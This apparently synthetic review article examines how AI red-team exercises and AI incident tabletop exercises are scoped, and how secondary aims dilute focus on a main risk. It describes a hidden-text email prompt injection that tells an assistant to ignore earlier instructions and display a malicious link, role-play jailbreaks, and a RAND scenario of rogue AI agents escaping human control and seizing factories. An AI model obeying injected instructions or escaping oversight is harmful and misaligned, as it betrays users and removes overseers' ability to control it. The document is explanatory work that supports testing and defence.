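# How AI red-team and incident-response exercises are scoped and kept on their main risk

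## What the scope of an exercise is, and how a main risk loses weight in it

Organisations that build or run AI systems use two main kinds of exercise to prepare for failures. In a red-team exercise, people or automated agents attack an AI system for a limited time to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses. In an incident exercise, staff respond to a simulated incident, such as a customer-service agent that has begun to leak account details, to test both their own readiness and the plans they would follow.

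The scope of an exercise consists of its objectives, its scenario, the systems and people in it, its length and the actions it permits. Many exercises have more than one purpose. A company that sets out to learn whether its model would help someone build a weapon may also want to train new testers, compare the model with its predecessor and have something to publish. These extra purposes may do no harm, but they may also leave the company knowing less about the weapon question than it thinks it does.

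### Red-team exercises and benchmarks

The term "red team" comes from military war games, in which American planners set a red enemy against their own blue side. Computer security adopted it for testers who try to break into a network, and AI testers took it from computer security. Its meaning became less precise as it spread. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. CSET (2025) reported that participants generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods, but also that the field had no best practices for it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them manual and 190 automated, and found engagements that lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks.

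*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of the work of Microsoft's AI Red Team, describes an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden text telling the assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and display a malicious link. The red team plays the scammer. If the assistant displays the link, the team has found a weakness and can record the steps that reproduce it.

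A benchmark is a standardised test that gives every model the same tasks and scoring. Red teams give up some comparability so that they can adapt. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a key advantage of red teams is that they can design inputs for a particular system and search for its worst behaviour. They can also explore harms that no test covers yet, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red-teaming is not safety benchmarking. In practice the two overlap. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that some, such as NVIDIA's Garak, run a ready-made set of prompts based on a fixed idea of the attack.

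A red team that elicits a harm has shown that the weakness exists, but failing to elicit it usually shows much less, since testers with little access or few resources often miss bugs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) finds that if a harm is frequent enough, a benchmark of modest size can certify that category, and a clean result then outweighs a single reproduced failure. Below a certain harm rate, however, no passive benchmark of feasible size supplies the required evidence. The calculation comes from a security vendor's research lab and assumes roughly independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. It implies that the rarer a harm is, the more important it is for an exercise not to lose attempts on it.

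### Incident exercises, from the meeting room to full scale

The vocabulary for incident exercises is more settled, and much of it comes from American emergency management. The federal doctrine is the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), and planners who follow it distinguish exercises in which people discuss the response from exercises in which they carry it out. The doctrine is still in use, as shown by the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a call for public comment on the programme's documentation.

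In a tabletop exercise, the players sit together and talk through how they would respond to a scenario that a facilitator presents, without touching a live system. In the simplest version, the scenario stays constant, according to *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). In a more advanced one, the facilitator adds injects, pieces of new information that prompt a decision. For the leaking customer-service agent, an inject might be a call from a journalist who already has some of the data.

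In a drill, staff carry out a single function. For example, the on-call engineer actually revokes the agent's credentials while someone times it. In a functional exercise, the response team works in real time on events that controllers feed it from a prepared list, but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. In a full-scale exercise, several organisations mobilise staff and resources as if the incident were real, which typically makes it the most complex and costly type.

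The types of exercise differ in what they can show. A tabletop may reveal that the legal and security teams each expect the other to call the regulator. It cannot establish that anyone can revoke the credentials in ten minutes, but a drill can. None of these types is a benchmark, because planners fit each scenario to the players' own organisation. A drill comes closest, since evaluators measure its results against an established standard. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, ran 31 tabletop exercises with American health departments and concluded that the field still needed reliable measures of how well an exercise went.

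### The parts of a scope

*HSEEP* defines scope narrowly, as the type of exercise, its participants, its location and its duration. Here it also covers every other choice that limits what the exercise can reveal. These choices depend on one another, in a rough order.

The scope of an exercise depends on the decision it is meant to inform, such as whether to release a model or approve an incident plan. CSET observed that a company with a product to sell may care about false outputs and banned content, while an organisation concerned with national security may care mostly about harm to a whole society. Emergency planners base the purpose of an exercise on risk assessments, existing plans and lessons from earlier exercises, but also on the conditions of their grants, so an exercise can have a second aim before anyone starts writing the scenario.

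The decision determines the target risk, which is the harm or failure the exercise is meant to test. The primary objective is the one question about that risk that the exercise must answer. Secondary objectives are anything else the organisers want from the exercise, such as training, publicity, better relations with a partner agency or a trial of a new framework. Under *HSEEP*, an objective should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. In the model example, city staff must send out a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it. The doctrine sets no limit on the number of objectives per exercise beyond "a reasonable number".

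The threat model comes next. It describes who or what causes the harm, with what access and means, by what path and to what end. Bullwinkel and colleagues build theirs from a system, an actor, the actor's techniques, the weakness those techniques exploit and the impact. They start with the impact and work back to the paths that lead to it, because a team that starts from a favourite attack is less likely to find something tied to a real risk. The threat model also determines what counts as a harmful output. In an incident exercise, the scenario has the same role, and planners choose it only after they have fixed the objectives.

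Participants and access should match the threat model. Feffer and colleagues found red-teamers who ranged from lay crowdworkers to licensed professionals, and targets that ranged from a chat window to deployed systems that take actions themselves. A mismatch wastes effort. Microsoft's team gives the example of malicious instructions in base64, an encoding that makes text look unreadable. A large model may decode and follow the instructions, but a small one may not understand them at all, so there is little point in attacking it that way. Access can also be too narrow. CSET pointed out that if the concern is an attacker using a model against a particular network, testing the model alone leaves out the network.

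Planners should base the length of an exercise on how long the players need to address its objective, within the available resources. Dausey and colleagues' tabletop exercises lasted between two and eight hours. The rules of engagement are the written limits on what the attackers may do and which systems they may touch. Incident exercises have a related document, the extent of play agreement, in which each organisation commits to taking part.

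Evaluation is the last item on the list, but planners should draft it early. Emergency planners do so before they write the scenario. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, a rapid review, stresses evaluation methods that closely fit the exercise's purpose. After an incident exercise, the organisers write an after-action report on what happened and what should change. The usual measure for a red-team exercise is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated judge scores as having produced the harmful behaviour.

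That figure is less plain than it looks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates really count goals, and that some studies treat a goal as met if any one of many attempts succeeds. An attack that works once in a hundred tries then succeeds about 98 percent of the time, given 392 tries. Judges also make mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the measured rate will on average be

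TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In one worked example two systems both have a true rate of 50 percent, and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on each. One system scores 46 percent on average and the other 60, because the judge errs in different directions.

### Training people, testing people, testing a plan

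Exercise objectives conflict most easily when they sound alike. Training improves people's ability to do a task, evaluating people tests whether they can already do it, and validating a plan tests whether the plan works when competent people follow it. *The Role of Competing Objectives in Exercise Design and Evaluation*, an essay by an exercise practitioner, adds a further level, the performance of the whole response, because people can follow a plan perfectly and still fail the public it was meant to serve.

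Suppose the team handling the leaking agent takes three hours to shut it down. If everyone in the room knew the plan, the plan is probably at fault. If half of them had never read it, the exercise tested their preparation and revealed little about the plan. If the facilitator stopped play twice to explain the procedure, the three hours is not a meaningful measurement, although the session may well have been useful to the team.

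### Four forms of dilution

Dilution here means that the target risk gets less effort, attention or evidential weight because the exercise also serves other aims. The term is not settled in this literature. The definition combines the idea of competing objectives, from emergency planning, with that of validity, from research on AI measurement. Four forms should be distinguished, because an exercise can avoid one and still suffer from another.

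The simplest way for a main risk to lose weight is for fewer hours or attempts to go to it. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control*, a review, reports a lesson from an Irish exercise that when organisers test too many parts of an emergency response, the public health response can become a lower priority. How much effort an extra goal takes from the main risk depends on whether it competes for the same hours.

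Even when an exercise's hours stay the same, a facilitator with a training aim may help the players so much that the exercise no longer tests them. In 13 of the 31 exercises that Dausey and colleagues ran, the facilitator took an active part, leading the discussion and adding questions or prompts. An active facilitator can make sure that the players reach the questions that matter, but one who asks whether anyone has called the state laboratory in effect tells the players to call it. The practitioner's essay makes the same complaint about slowing an exercise down so that responders can follow. Organisers who do that have little ground for saying they tested the capability, unless the responders repeat the performance under harder and more realistic conditions.

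Dilution of measurement happens after testing, when results from different categories are pooled into one number. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules) that used 160 test requests, ten in each of 16 categories. A model that complied with all ten requests in one category and refused everything else would have a pooled success rate of about 6 percent. A reader who saw only that rate could not know that the safeguards in one category had failed completely, even if that category was the exercise's target risk.

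Substitution, in which an easier harm stands in for the target, is harder to spot because the exercise appears to be about the right thing. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and their reports rarely compare what a person could do with the model against what the same person could do with an ordinary web search. An organisation that fears its model will help someone build a weapon therefore tests only whether the model will talk about weapons. Some substitutes are even weaker. The supposedly harmful requests in the jailbreak study included one for tips on using adult dating apps, and Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with only one of the study's ten requests about political activity would clearly breach OpenAI's policy.

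They treat this as a failure of validity and do not blame competing aims. That is fair, since testers can pick poor test items while pursuing a single goal. Substitution counts as dilution when testers make the swap to serve another aim, such as building a large and easily comparable set of prompts.

### A wrong target and a broken boundary

Two other faults can spoil an exercise even without dilution. One is choosing the wrong target risk. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires a team to test its vault. If the bank worries about burglars, it gives the team lockpicks and rope, and if it worries about a smooth talker persuading an employee to open the vault, it gives the team personnel files. A bank that hands out lockpicks when the smooth talker is the real danger can run a tightly focused exercise and still come away with false confidence. Cutting secondary aims would not help, because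 the bank needs a better threat model.

The other fault is to let a test touch systems outside its boundary. If an automated attacker meant to probe a test copy of a service reaches the live service or another company's servers instead, it may still be testing exactly the risk its operators wanted to study. The failure is in the rules of engagement, or in the technical barriers that should enforce them. The harm falls on outsiders, and closer attention to the target risk would not have protected them.

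## How AI red-team exercises set objectives, instructions and teams: the published record

Red-team testers get much of their scope from written instructions that specify what to look for, what counts as a find and where to stop. The largest collection of such instructions is Feffer and colleagues' 2026 review of 228 exercises and methods. They searched research databases and followed citations from earlier reviews, leaving out tests of ordinary computer networks, collections of fixed jailbreak prompts, and attacks on a model's internals that had no instructions to analyse. Three of them then read overlapping parts of the collection and grouped the differences they saw.

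### Thirteen dimensions of instructions

The review sorts the differences into thirteen dimensions, each with a range. The ends of each range are general trends, and a single exercise can be near one end on some dimensions and near the other end on others.

| Dimension | One end of the range | The other end |
|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Any harmful behaviour | One named area, such as medicine |
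| Length | A single line | Several hundred words |
| Examples | None | Complete worked attacks |
| Definition of harm | None | Many categories, with criteria for each |
| Expertise | No stated requirement | Licensed professionals |
| Target and access | A chat window on a text model | Programmatic access to deployed agents |
| Conduct | Forbidden actions and firm limits | An order to disregard ethical constraints |
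| Role | Writing prompts only | Separate prompting, judging and reporting |
| Evaluation | A yes-or-no flag afterwards | A score fed back during the attack |
| Form of findings | Free-form notes | A fixed template or data format |
| Resources | Thirty minutes, or a set number of queries | Two weeks, or until a stopping rule is met |
| Timing | Everyone together, in person | Separate small tasks or unattended runs |
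| Incentives | Pay or prizes | Appeals to AI safety, or reward signals for agents |

Two exercises can therefore test the same system for the same class of harm and have almost nothing else in common. The risk domain matters most for keeping an exercise on its main risk. In an appendix, Feffer and colleagues list 21 of the 38 manual works as aimed at specific categories of harm and five as open-ended. They put the other twelve under neither heading.

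A specific category can still be broad. Meta asked crowdworkers to make a chatbot use offensive language, and its instructions defined hate speech, personal attacks and profanity. Workers judged each reply by whether it would be acceptable in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online. The instructions did not specify what kind of user might provoke such language, or why. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, came closer to ranking its aims. It asked cybersecurity professionals, paid $2,000 for ten hours, to prioritize severe vulnerabilities, move on if they found none, and note lesser ones along the way. In a Korean study, participants received $38 to find harmful responses built on stereotypes about provincial universities and to collect diverse examples. These aims can conflict, because a participant who finds one stereotype that reliably produces harmful responses must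 choose between pursuing it and looking for another.

Scoring rules and length limits also influence what testers try. The review describes a competition in which an attack scored nothing if it took too many conversational turns, and Meta capped each message at 30 words. Such limits make entries easier to compare, but they give testers little reason to pursue harms that build up slowly.

Organisers instruct automated attackers differently from people. They give people limits on what they may do, but often tell an AI attacker that no legal or ethical limits apply, because its own safety training might otherwise stop it. They more often assign people a particular domain, since they recruit them for what they know. Some automated methods are not given a named harm. They learn what to look for from example data or from a classifier, a program that labels outputs as harmful or harmless, so whoever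 built the data or the classifier has in effect chosen the target risk.

None of the review's thirteen dimensions records how many objectives an exercise had or which came first, and the appendix gives a duration for only nine of the 38 manual works. The review therefore does not show how often a second objective took time away from the first. It is good evidence of how widely instructions vary, and the accompanying simulations test whether the wording changes results.

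### Broad aims and repeated attacks

An earlier survey, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), examined six cases more closely: Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker convention. The goals ranged from investigating national security risks to uncovering "harmful" behaviour in general, and broad goals were more common. Nobody can map everything that might go wrong with a general-purpose model, so developers hoped that a loose brief would lead testers to try many different approaches.

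It did not always do so. According to the survey, some evaluators with limited time kept probing the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there. The study cited for this gives a different explanation, although the survey's account sounds like a clear case of an easier risk displacing the main one.

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on language models of various sizes and with various safety measures. Each worker chose a topic, held a conversation that usually ran to between one and four turns, and rated how well the attack had gone. Five conversations made up one task, which paid between $7.50 and $9.50 on the main platform. Some workers saved time with a template that asked for an insulting term for a given group, starting with a given letter. They could produce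 many attacks with little thought by changing the group and the letter.

Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to pay, because a worker who finishes more tasks in an hour earns more. Workers were paid for completed conversations, whether or not the model misbehaved, and the template made attempts quick. It did not necessarily make harm easy to produce. Attacks that sought offensive language seemed less successful than attacks that sought advice on violence, although that impression comes from a visual map of the attacks coloured by the workers' own ratings. If pay explains the pattern, the exercise would need to change how it pays workers, whereas if harm was easy to produce, it would need to change the choice of topics.

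In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues also claim more broadly that crowdsourced teams typically concentrated on areas where attacks succeeded easily. They cite both the Anthropic study and a report on the DEF CON event, so the claim does not depend on the crowdworkers alone. The Anthropic study supports a narrower claim, that some paid testers repeated themselves, probably because repetition earned them money.

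The Anthropic data had other gaps, unrelated to templates. The researchers told workers to "make the AI behave badly", offered a few sample topics and encouraged creativity. About 80 percent of the attacks came from roughly 50 people. Reviewers labelled a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common labels, while terrorism, self-harm and child abuse were less common. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, even though the models had trained partly on Python. They could have mentioned code in the instructions but chose not to, to avoid limiting workers' creativity, and they said they did not know the right balance between guidance and creativity. Colleagues testing informally found that the model would produce harmful content if asked to play a malevolent character, but the released data contained no attacks of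 this type.

The study also had more than one purpose, since the researchers wanted to discover, measure and reduce harmful outputs. At each turn, a worker saw two possible responses and picked the more harmful one. This gave the worker two chances to get a harmful response, and it gave the researchers pairs of responses for training a second model to score harmlessness. The same procedure therefore helped them both find and reduce harmful outputs, without obviously compromising either aim.

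To train the scoring model, the researchers needed a lot of data from a large model that they had only prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. The prompted model received 17,739 attacks, about 46 percent of the total, while a model of the same size that they had trained with human feedback to be harmless received 3,081. Ganguli and colleagues state that they collected the extra attacks for training data, so this is an unusually clear case of an additional purpose determining where effort went. It does not prove that the additional purpose diluted work on a main risk, because the exercise had no single target risk and the researchers might not have paid for the extra attacks if they had not needed the data.

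### How OpenAI and Microsoft choose teams, access and tasks

The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues found that teams were made up of experts picked by the developer, crowds recruited online or at an event, or language models set to attack other models. Crowd members had about 30 to 50 minutes per task, while two developers reported six or seven months of continuing tests before release. Crowd members would not have time to find a harm that takes a specialist weeks to draw out, however well their instructions were written.

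*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI first considers what it does not know about a model and which threat models apply, then recruits people to match. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misleading images and biased depictions mattered more. OpenAI staff usually make the first selection of priorities because they see the early test results, and outside experts then narrow or widen it.

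Ideally, each area comes with a question or hypothesis about "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what". The company's published examples meet that standard unevenly. For the natural sciences, testers are to ask where the model's abilities would change the speed, cost or expertise that a dangerous task requires. For violence and self-harm, the sample question is whether the model refuses to give answers that support them, which covers the model's output but not whether it would affect anyone.

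The version of the model that testers receive depends on what the company wants to learn. A version without safeguards can reveal the underlying risk, but the findings may be out of date by the time the product ships. A version with some safeguards lets testers examine refusals, and one with nearly all of them lets testers attack the whole system. Only the released product has every protection in its final form, including enforcement against abusive accounts, and by then the public is already using it. A team asked to judge the safeguards on an unfinished model would therefore be assessing a system that nobody will use, even if it kept to its task.

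Ahmad and colleagues describe open-ended instructions for exploring new risks and more structured ones, with set domains and threat models, for known risks. The interface also has an effect, since one that resembles ChatGPT encourages people to explore freely, while a data-labelling interface directs them to particular tasks.

OpenAI wants outside testers to find new risks, stress-test safeguards, supply expertise the company lacks, and provide an independent assessment that strengthens trust in the results. It also reuses what they produce. During tests of GPT-4o, a model that can converse by voice, testers found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI used the recordings to help build a check for that fault, and their range of accents also helped it test the model's general abilities. This reuse happens after the attack, so it need not take any of the testers'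 time. Documentation does, since testers usually record each exchange in a set format, often with a category, a risk level and the reasons for it. In its paper, OpenAI does not break down hours by goal, so it is unclear how much time documentation takes.

Microsoft's team works on more products and defines its role more strictly. By October 2024 it had completed more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, according to Bullwinkel and colleagues. In 2021 it concentrated on application security. It has since spent a growing share of its operations on harmful content, while continuing to check for data theft and leaked passwords. The team identifies risks but leaves repairs to the product teams, and other groups at the company run the standard safety benchmarks, so neither task takes time away from its attacks.

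Within an operation, Microsoft's red team decides what to test partly by considering the product's intended use. The same language model might assist a novelist or summarise patient records, and the second use carries far more risk. The team also tests for harms that can occur without an attacker. In one operation, testers posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without specifying either person's gender, and sent each prompt 50 times to see which genders the images showed. The team considers harmful output probably worse when an ordinary user encounters it by accident than when a determined attacker obtains it.

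When neither the team nor an automated judge can assess an output, the team brings in specialists, particularly for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. Anthropic had the same difficulty when some of its crowdworkers asked a model for instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine. Ganguli and colleagues could not be sure that they knew enough to tell a working recipe from a useless one.

### Public events with several purposes

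Public events usually have more than one use. They bring in people a company would not normally recruit, and they can also introduce newcomers to AI testing and show the public that testing takes place.

At DEF CON in 2023, convention attendees tested models from various developers. Feffer and colleagues (2024) report that participants could reach the models only through an interface and could complete only a single task. That design lets many people take part, but it suits attacks that work quickly. Their survey warns that under such time limits, risks that are more complicated to attack may go completely untested. A short session may still be a worthwhile introduction for newcomers, even if it reveals little about the hardest risks.

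An exercise at the 2024 Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) combined two aims more explicitly. Its red teamers had to attack models and judge whether NIST AI 600-1, a generative AI risk management document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, was a useful framework. In the 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues classify the exercise as having fewer than 100 participants, who worked in teams at the same time for hours to days. It covered specific categories of harm, did not restrict methods and offered non-monetary incentives. The review lists the participants' role as evaluating outputs rather than writing prompts, a single label that does not adequately describe an exercise with both aims.

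Judging the framework could have taken time from the attacks. It could also have helped, if a team used the document's categories to find a harm it would otherwise have missed. To tell whether it helped or hurt, a reader would need at least the hours or attempts each team spent on each task, and preferably results from similar teams that only attacked. The review does not report this split for CAMLIS, nor does the 2024 survey for DEF CON, so neither supports even a rough estimate of how much effort the second purpose took.

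### The charge that red teams neglect threat models

In "Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?" (2024), Feffer and colleagues argue that many exercises never settle what they are defending against. They examined 104 research papers on red-teaming and jailbreaks and divided the risks into two kinds. "Dissentive" risks, such as hate speech, are those whose definition or seriousness people dispute. "Consentive" risks, such as leaked private data or insecure code, are those people agree a system should never produce. Sixty-nine papers dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive risks, 14 with both and two with neither.

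From this they conclude that researchers have spent too much effort on outputs that may be acceptable in some contexts and too little on outputs that are never acceptable. They also found little agreement about what the attacker can do. In some papers the attacker can only type prompts, while in others the attacker can tamper with a model's training data.

The count shows a tilt in the research literature, but it is weak evidence of misplaced effort because it weights small and large papers equally and ignores severity. The sorting is also debatable. The survey uses bomb-building instructions as an example of a disputed risk, since some people would accept them in some contexts. But according to a note in the survey, researchers often choose that question because developers have said their models should refuse it, so an answer clearly shows that a safeguard has failed.

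The complaint is stronger when AI red-teaming is compared with computer security. According to the survey, a computer security red team models a particular adversary and maps a system's weaknesses as that adversary would see them. Security testers also have a clearer idea of success. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers can usually reproduce and explain a conventional vulnerability, and that its severity is fairly easy to judge. In one video-processing product, Microsoft's team found an outdated component that let an attacker reach internal systems through a malicious file. The developers updated the component and isolated it.

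Success is harder to define when an attack aims to elicit harmful content. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate the success of 1,000 attacks, and agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. A red team can name an adversary, as computer security teams do, but it must still define what counts as a successful attack.

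Developers have replied to the criticism partly by pointing to their methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer their account in part as an answer to scepticism about red-teaming, and OpenAI's paper puts threat models among the first decisions of a campaign. These replies show that two large companies have a procedure, but not how often it changed what a team tested or whether other organisations have anything similar. The 2026 review's 21 manual red-teaming works with specific categories of harm do not settle the matter either, because a category such as offensive language does not specify who would cause the harm or how.

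The other reply is that breadth is itself useful. Testers who look only for harms that someone has already described may miss those that come with a new capability, such as GPT-4o's imitation of voices. Similarly, reviewers in the Anthropic study often had to label an attack "Other" because none of their 19 named topics fitted. The 2024 survey partly agrees. It says that narrow instructions can bias testers towards the problems the organisers already had in mind, but that vague ones can yield findings with little bearing on real use.

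Both sides are right, because open and narrow briefs suit different exercises. An open brief makes sense when a developer is exploring an unfamiliar model, but not when it has to decide whether a model would help a particular kind of attacker, because attempts spent on other questions leave that one less well answered.

### Selective records without comparison groups

This evidence comes only from exercises that someone chose to publish. Ganguli and colleagues observed that most organisations have strong reasons not to share red-team findings, which may be offensive or embarrassing. Developers released examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases in the 2024 survey, and details of the tests for national security risks stayed private. Some works in the 2026 review mention red-teaming without describing the instructions, and others withhold them to prevent misuse. Where people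 met in person, organisers may also have clarified the task aloud without recording this in the report.

The omissions probably skew the published record. A tightly focused test of whether a model can help with a weapon is among the least likely to be published in full, while a broad exercise with crowdworkers or a conference audience is much easier to publish. Exercises may therefore be more focused in practice than the published ones are, though nobody outside the companies can check.

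Even with better disclosure, these accounts could not show whether a second aim causes testers to leave a risk alone, because none compares an exercise that had a second aim with a similar one that did not. The cause may equally be the pay, the time limit, the wording or a lack of expertise. The Anthropic study came closest to an experiment. It assigned workers to models at random without telling them which model they had, which allowed a fair comparison between models. But all the workers had the same broad goal, so the study could not show what they would have found with a narrower one.

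## How AI incident exercises set objectives, scenarios and participants: case reports

Government agencies and research institutes have published the fullest accounts of AI incident exercises. Nearly all of these exercises were tabletops. The organisers generally describe their aims, scenario and participants, so a reader can compare the risk they meant to test with the one the participants spent their time on.

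### CISA's two exercises and the playbook they produced

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the protection of American critical infrastructure, ran two AI tabletop exercises in 2024 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for the first, a four-hour exercise on 13 June at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. They worked through a simulated cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system.

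CISA limited the exercise largely through its definition of an incident. The incident had to threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that it enabled or created, or of information stored on either. These are the standard concerns of computer security, and they mean that data stays private, nobody tampers with it, and the people who need it can reach it. The incident also had to disrupt the AI system's behaviour badly enough to require intervention.

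An attack that corrupts the AI system controlling a water plant clearly meets that definition. A chatbot that gives a user working instructions for a weapon probably does not, because nobody has compromised the chatbot and it is running without disruption. A recruitment tool that rejects older applicants probably falls outside it too. The definition kept the players focused on security failures and excluded much of what AI red teams look for, a sensible choice for a cybersecurity agency.

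The objectives were less selective. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency's page on both exercises, lists four and calls all of them primary:

- explore opportunities to share information about incidents involving AI-enabled systems;
- examine how companies respond to an AI incident that unfolds in several stages;
- find improvements to response plans, information sharing and resilience;
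- assess what government, industry and international participants need in order to share information and work together.

Three of the four concern information sharing at least in part, and only the second is directly about how a company would handle an attack. In effect, the exercise was about what companies and the government would tell each other during an attack. There was little time for anything deeper. If 50 people had taken turns speaking for four hours, each would have had less than five minutes, which is hardly enough to examine one company's procedures.

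CISA also wanted to build relationships. CyberScoop quoted Clayton Romans, an associate director of the collaborative, as saying that part of the work was agreeing on a vocabulary with companies new to the field and connecting them with longer-standing partners. This was close to the exercise's main question, since companies that use the same word for different kinds of incident will struggle to warn each other. In an exercise on technical containment, the same work could have taken time away from the main question.

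The scenario had three modules. CISA did not release their details at the time, according to CyberScoop, but has since posted scenario documents for the series on its website.

In the second exercise, CISA tested a draft playbook for working together during AI security incidents. The players came from AI companies and from critical infrastructure organisations that were already putting AI into their operations, so they included people who might have to use the playbook. CISA gives the same four objectives for both exercises, although validating a plan is a different task from exploring what it should contain. The third objective, on improving response plans, is the closest to testing the draft.

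Friedman (2024), in *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook*, reported that the playbook was due by the end of 2024. CISA finished it under a slightly different title, the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. It guides the collaborative's partners on voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and explains what CISA may do with that information. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, said in the agency's announcement that about 150 specialists had shaped the playbook through the two exercises. Its content fits the objectives' emphasis on information sharing.

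It is harder to tell whether the second exercise improved the playbook. Cisco wrote that the process had made the document practical and actionable, but Cisco took part in the exercise and sells security products. CISA's page on the exercises does not identify any resulting changes to the draft. The exercise was also a discussion, so it could not show whether a company would actually call the government while its customers' data was leaking.

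### An attack with no known author

RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, has run dozens of AI crisis games in a series called Infinite Potential. The games concern artificial general intelligence (AGI) and the crises that might precede it. AGI is a hypothetical technology that, by one common definition, could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In many of the games, players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in an emergency. Players need no preparation, and a facilitator leads them through two turns in two hours. The crisis usually gets worse in the second turn.

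*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that the attackers are autonomous AI agents that have spread through systems worldwide and begun to take over factories.

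Smith and colleagues had two target risks in mind: a large cyberattack that used AI, perhaps under a state's direction, and loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. The two risks seemed to belong together because a rogue agent would act through computer networks, at least at first. Smith and colleagues still leaned towards loss of control because people often describe its potential scale as very large.

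In all four runs, however, the players discussed who was responsible for the attack and whether China was involved, which did not assume a loss of control. Their whole response depended on the answer. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war that called for assertive steps to prevent further Chinese moves, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had launched it, the players might need a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they needed China's rapid cooperation to lock down networks. They could not easily mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time.

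Geopolitics was relevant to the exercise's main risk because a government under attack from a rogue agent probably would not know at first what was attacking it. It might retaliate against the wrong country and lose the partner it most needed. Uncertainty about the attacker is therefore part of the loss-of-control problem, and an exercise that removed it would be easier than the real event.

The uncertainty still took up time. If the two turns were equally long, players had about an hour to discuss agents they knew to be out of control. They had started discussing containment before they knew this. In every run, they asked whether the United States could shut down vulnerable machines on a large scale, and they wanted ways to switch off only the riskiest ones. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that an attacker might have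 compromised.

Smith and colleagues wanted to know what judgments players tried to make, what capabilities they wished they had and what plans they thought the government should write. Dedicated notetakers recorded all three, including needs that players only implied. The players asked for faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan. An exercise with these questions will almost inevitably produce a list of missing capabilities and plans, so the list is good evidence of what players felt they lacked but much weaker evidence that the items would help.

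The players' backgrounds also differed. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. All 11 players in the fourth run had government experience, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts. RAND sought this variety because it did not know whose experience would matter in an AGI crisis. The variety makes agreement across the runs more convincing, but the pooled findings mix the views of people who have advised presidents and people who have never worked in government.

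RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. In all four runs, players began without knowing who the attacker was. RAND would have to tell a comparable group who the attacker was from the start to find out whether players would learn more about containing rogue agents that way.

### Scenarios that bring in other crises

On 8 April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation alongside a symposium on emerging technologies in Washington. Its *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes how participants first heard about the institute's research on malicious use, system failures and cybersecurity, then played the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department, the Chinese government and others.

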